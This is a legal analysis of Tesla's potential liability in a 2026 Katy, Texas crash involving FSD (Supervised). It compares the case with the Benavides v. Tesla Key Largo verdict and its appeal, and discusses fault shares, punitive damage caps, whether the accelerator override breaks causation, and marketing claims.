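| Tesla's share of fault | Butler's share of fault | Most that Tesla owes the family | Most that Butler owes the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Nothing | $10 million |
| 10% | 90% | $1 million | $10 million |
| 33% | 67% | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| 50% | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 51% | 49% | $10 million | $4.9 million |

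Butler was delivering food for DoorDash and is unlikely to have millions of dollars. If he and his insurer could pay only $100,000, the family would collect $3.4 million with Tesla 33% responsible, $5.1 million at 50%, and the full $10 million at 51%.

The reason Butler pressed the pedal could also affect how the jury divides fault. A driver who loses consciousness without warning is generally not negligent, so if the jury believed Butler's statement that he passed out, it might assign him no fault. Tesla would then owe all the damages if the jury found that a defect caused the death, and nothing otherwise.

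To win punitive damages from Tesla, the family would need clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence, malice or fraud, and a unanimous jury. Texas also caps punitive damages, except in cases involving certain serious crimes. The usual cap for each defendant is twice the economic damages plus up to $750,000 of the non-economic damages, or $200,000 if that is higher. If $1 million of the $10 million were for economic losses such as medical bills and the rest for grief and pain, the cap would be $2.75 million.

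### The Key Largo trial

The closest precedent is *Benavides v. Tesla*, the federal case over the Key Largo crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He was on the phone to American Airlines to book a flight when he dropped the phone and reached for it, according to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* on the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog. With his foot on the accelerator, he ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her.

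McGee settled with the Benavides family, leaving Tesla as the defendant at trial. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three design defects:

- drivers could turn it on away from the divided highways it was designed for;
- it did too little to keep them attentive;
- the car did not brake for the Tahoe.

They also alleged that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear it.

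According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that the car's crash data did not exist, and an independent researcher then recovered the data. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that Bloom had found neither bad faith nor any harm to the plaintiffs' case, and complained that their lawyers had still used the episode to suggest a cover-up.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had watched the road and braked, and he had driven through that junction dozens of times. Tesla said that in 2019 only one car, a hands-free Cadillac, restricted its driver assistance to particular roads, and only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. It also said no car then on sale could have prevented the collision at McGee's speed. The Model S had detected the Tahoe, but only through test software that gathered data and could not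 operate the brakes.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Electrek interpreted the verdict as a finding that Tesla's marketing and weak driver monitoring had given drivers a false sense of what the car could do. That is plausible, but the percentages alone do not show how much weight the jurors gave each alleged defect.

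### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, three weeks after the Katy crash. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. That reduction would bring the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to roughly $170 million.

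In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argued that the award had no legal basis because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That finding is not decisive, because punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) gives Tesla a better argument, because a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages there on what Tesla describes as a nearly identical record. Federal courts must apply Florida law in such cases, so they give considerable weight to decisions by Florida's appeals courts.

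The appeal appears to have still been pending in early December 2026. The Eleventh Circuit's decision will not bind a Texas court, and a ruling on punitive damages would matter little in the Katy case because Texas has its own cap on them. A ruling that McGee alone caused his crash would be more useful to Tesla, which could cite it as persuasive reasoning.

### Key Largo and Katy compared

| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
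|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot, on a road it was not designed for | FSD (Supervised), on a type of road it is intended for |
| Speed | About 62 mph in a 45 mph zone | 73 mph in a 30 mph zone |
| Accelerator | Never above 20% | Up to 100% |
| Driver's account | Reached for a dropped phone | Says he passed out |
| Warnings to the driver | 23 lockouts in three months; no alert in about the last 66 seconds | Nothing public about the final minutes |
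| Marketing | "Autopilot", a 2016 promotional video and statements by Musk | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)"; family alleges deception |
| Data | Dispute over whether Tesla had the crash data | Police downloaded records from the car; Tesla's full logs are not public |

The family's case is weaker than the Florida plaintiffs' on most of these points. The family cannot argue that Tesla should have kept FSD off a residential street, and the car had a cabin camera, which the Florida plaintiffs said McGee's car should have used to monitor him. Butler also exceeded the speed limit by much more than McGee did. Electrek, which expects Butler to bear most of the blame, called fully pressing the accelerator a "more aggressive driver action" than reaching for a phone.

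The Barbours have a better argument in one respect, because Butler had more reason than McGee to expect the software to deal with the end of the street. FSD normally handles stop signs and turns, while McGee knew that his car would not stop at the junction unless he braked. This would help the family only if Butler was relying on the software in the last few seconds, and the pedal reading suggests that he had taken control of the speed himself.

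Neither victim was in the Tesla or had agreed to its risks, and a jury is unlikely to blame either woman. In earlier cases, Tesla could often blame the conduct of the person who had died.

### Whether the override breaks the chain of causation

In the Florida case, Tesla argued that a carmaker is not liable for the harm reckless drivers cause. McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, so Tesla said that he was driving the car and that Autopilot had not caused the crash. Tesla will probably make the same argument about Butler, with stronger evidence from the pedal data.

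This description leaves out that, in the Florida case, the car kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator. In a post comparing the two crashes, Marquette University Law School adds that, according to the trial evidence, the override did not disable automatic emergency braking or collision warnings either. A driver who has taken control of the speed may still be relying on the software for other driving tasks.

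The plaintiffs reply that a manufacturer should design against foreseeable misuse. In Texas, a later act breaks the chain of causation if it is a "new and independent cause", which generally means one that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. Tesla would find it hard to argue that an accelerator override was unforeseeable. Tesla invites drivers in its manual to press the accelerator when FSD hesitates, and Obstacle-Aware Acceleration exists because drivers sometimes press the pedal by mistake. NHTSA's 2021 review described many crashes in which Tesla drivers had pressed the pedal almost to the floor.

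Deliberately accelerating to 73 mph is less predictable than a pedal error, but speeding has always been common. If Butler meant to brake, the family could argue that Tesla knew drivers sometimes press the accelerator instead of the brake and protected against this mistake only at low speed.

Tesla could accept that it foresaw such pedal presses and still argue that a flawless version of FSD would have made no difference, because the driver would have overridden that too. This argument applies if the family proposes a better FSD as the alternative design, but not if it proposes a car that limits the effect of the pedal.

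Tesla also warns that verdicts like the one in Florida will discourage carmakers from introducing safety features, since almost any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, replied in CBT News that the case was against Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment" of self-driving technology, not against the technology in general. Tesla's concern has some merit when plaintiffs demand a feature that hardly any car had at the time, but less when they demand a speed cap, because Tesla already uses one in Autopilot and would only have to extend it.

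### The dispute over marketing and names

Before the Florida trial, Bloom refused to strike out the claim for punitive damages and discussed Tesla's marketing at length in her ruling. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Musk had said that Teslas had "superhuman sensors" and that human intervention would soon make them less safe. Tesla objected that such statements were about future cars and had distracted the jury from the 2019 Model S.

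The marketing claim looks harder to prove in the Katy case. The product's name now includes "Supervised", and Butler's searches about FSD being too timid do not suggest that he expected it to drive at 73 mph. The family would need evidence of what Tesla told him, what he believed, and how that led to the crash. A claim under Texas's main consumer protection statute would face another obstacle, because that law protects people who buy or lease goods, or try to, and the Barbours did not buy the car. They could still use the marketing as evidence that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

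Proving who saw which statement has also been an issue in a class action by Tesla buyers, who said the company had misled them about self-driving. Tesla argued that nothing showed all of the buyers had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since "dismantled" the class, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported. A decision that buyers cannot sue as a group does not settle whether the statements were misleading. In a dispute over the name "Autopilot", California's motor vehicle department threatened Tesla's licences instead, and did not need to prove that an advertisement had caused a particular crash.

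### Cases that Tesla won and settled

Tesla won two trials in California in 2023, TTNews reported. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame. That verdict shows that jurors sometimes hold the driver fully responsible, but it is only a rough guide to the Katy case, because Butler's tests found no alcohol.

Tesla settled the case over the 2018 Mountain View crash just before trial. Both sides faced risk there, because a jury could have faulted Autopilot's steering or the driver's use of his phone. Tesla has also settled several other cases confidentially. Because the amounts of these settlements are secret, readers cannot judge from them how seriously Tesla took the claims.

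The Barbours' suit could also end in a settlement, which would compensate the family without the delay of an appeal. But no court would then decide whether a carmaker can be liable after a driver overrides its software by fully pressing the accelerator.
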